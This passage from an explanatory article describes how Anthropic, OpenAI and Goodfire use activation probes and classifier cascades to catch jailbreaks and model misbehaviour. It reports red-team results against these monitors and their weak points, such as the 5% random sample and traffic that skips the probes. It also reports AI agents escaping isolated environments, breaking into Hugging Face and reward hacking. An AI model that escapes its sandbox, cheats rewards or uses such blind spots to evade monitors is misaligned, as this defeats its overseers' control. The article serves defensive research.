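| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe with added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | About the same as a classifier that costs 25% |

The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. Still, the first two rows show how much the combining rule matters. The two probes have the same weights and use about the same amount of compute, but only the second is competitive with the larger text classifiers.

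Versions with 2, 4, 8 or 16 retrained layers all performed slightly worse than a fully retrained model, and retraining more layers did not clearly help. A developer who can run more than a linear probe could therefore start by retraining only the last layer. However, both this approach and the probe with the added question delay the answer slightly, because the main model has to process the extra text.

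Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then used the cheap methods as the first stage of a cascade, with the full-sized model retrained as a classifier for the second stage. This cascade has one threshold. Prompts below it pass, and the rest go to the second stage, so the total cost is

cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts passed on. Harmful prompts are too rare to affect the cost. If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the second stage, f must be below 9.9% for the cascade to cost a tenth as much as checking everything. The best cascades reduced the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. For a budget below 5% of the second stage's full cost, the moving-average probe was the best first stage.

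Some cascades again did slightly better than the second stage alone, because the two stages raised different false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this gain may disappear against attackers. None of their tests involved people attacking these probes directly. The 2,500 prompts from attackers had been aimed at other models with other classifiers.

### Reading the answer as well as the prompt

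A check on the prompt alone can miss harm that arises in the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced Anthropic's two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier". It reads the prompt, then keeps checking the answer in the context of that prompt as the main model writes it.

Anthropic tested it by paying people to look for jailbreaks that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. If one jailbreak worked on more than five questions, the researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability. They later used the same kind of test for a cascade of two exchange classifiers, with different questions and payments.

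| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the older system, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally easy to break and each query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four. The time needed to find a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Testers found four for the older system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

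The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. In the cascade, the first classifier cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Per exchange, in units of the second classifier's cost, that comes to

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage therefore accounted for 77% of the compute, even though its model used less per input, because it had to process all the traffic. Making the second stage more efficient could save little, but replacing the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute would reduce the total to about 0.1.

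The final system does this with a linear probe that reads the main model's activations while it writes. The training labels apply only to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score before the exchange is finished. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to the training to handle this. First, they average the scores over the last M tokens,

z_t = (s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−M+1}) / M

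so that a single high-scoring token cannot label a whole exchange harmful. Second, they weight the training loss toward the tokens that matter most for the label. Without this, the probe would have to call the opening words of a harmful exchange harmful even if they are perfectly ordinary. Wu and Wei's streaming probe follows this design.

When the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate language-model classifier. The two together are more robust than either alone because the probe picks up signals that the classifier misses.

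Anthropic ran this system on production traffic in "shadow" mode, where a monitor scores real conversations without affecting them. The system flagged 0.05% of them, compared with the 0.38% reported for the original system. It used less than 1/40 as much compute as the single exchange classifier and about an eighth as much as the cascade without probes. Removing the first model's compute would explain only about a fourfold reduction from that cascade. The rest may come from passing on fewer exchanges.

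At a flag rate of 0.05%, the monitor would flag 500 of a million requests, far fewer than the 33,000 false alarms in the earlier example. If 100 of the million requests were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 flags would still be false alarms. The flag rate also doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the monitor missed.

Anthropic again used paid attackers to test this. In more than 1,700 hours, none of them found a method that drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. This is the best published evidence that a system with a linear probe can withstand deliberate attacks, but it applies to the complete system, not the probe alone. The result may also depend on who was attacking. Testers in the programme had also found no such method against the cascade without probes, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

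*Constitutional Classifiers++* does not give a date for switching the system on. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic now uses probes as guardrails to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

The success rates of the Google and Anthropic systems are hard to compare. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that Google's probes read one layer and only the prompt, while Anthropic's read all layers and the whole exchange. Google also chose a harder subject, because many legitimate programming questions resemble requests for help with a cyberattack, whereas ordinary users seldom ask anything like a request for help with a nuclear weapon.

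### Monitoring agents at OpenAI

Both of those systems look for people who misuse a model. OpenAI uses probes to look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, unauthorised actions and cheating on evaluations. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic, with activation probes as the first layer.

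OpenAI expanded its monitoring after agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company acknowledges that its misbehaviour monitors were not running during that evaluation.

The layers use more computation as a case becomes more serious:

| Layer | What it does |
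|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Flag suspicious patterns in the model's activations |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | Reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools |
| 2. Investigative agent | Reconstructs events from the agent's full history and can run code in isolation |
| 3. Automated investigation | Compares the transcript with network logs and other records on sensitive workloads |

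After these layers, the system decides whether to alert a person. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if this causes false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI can use the random sample to estimate how much the probes miss. If the reviewer finds five cases of misbehaviour in the sample, a reasonable estimate is that the probes missed 100 in total, although anything from about 30 to 230 would be plausible. The sample is much less useful for catching rare events. If the probes miss a single serious case, the reviewer has only a 5% chance of seeing it. The probes would have to miss about 59 cases before the sample had a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample also limits how much of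 the reviewer's work the probes can replace, because the reviewer must read at least 5% of the traffic however accurate the probes become.

OpenAI sends some of its most sensitive internal traffic directly to the language-model reviewer, without screening it with probes first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that this applies to reinforcement learning runs on frontier models (training in which a model learns from rewards) and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI plans to check them at least every 30 minutes.

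To test the system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the July incident. Diario TI reports that in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI has published no independent validation. OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved the monitors, so the replay is weaker evidence than detecting a new incident would be.

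OpenAI reports that in September a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. But if that run already followed the arrangement described in October, it would have bypassed the probes, so the detection would be evidence that the later layers of monitoring work.

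OpenAI combines monitoring with alignment, isolated environments and safeguards that block unsafe behaviour, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. In *How we measure alignment*, the company acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that findings from its own researchers' use of the models may not apply elsewhere.

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying the internals of AI models, also uses probes to monitor agents. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) claims that models have a clear internal signal when they earn rewards by cheating, and that probes can detect it efficiently and in real time. Because Goodfire has a commercial interest in such monitors, operators should want independent tests on their own agents before relying on this claim. Goodfire has since used probe scores as part of the reward in training to discourage models from cheating.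 Booth reports that the company has tested this training method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.
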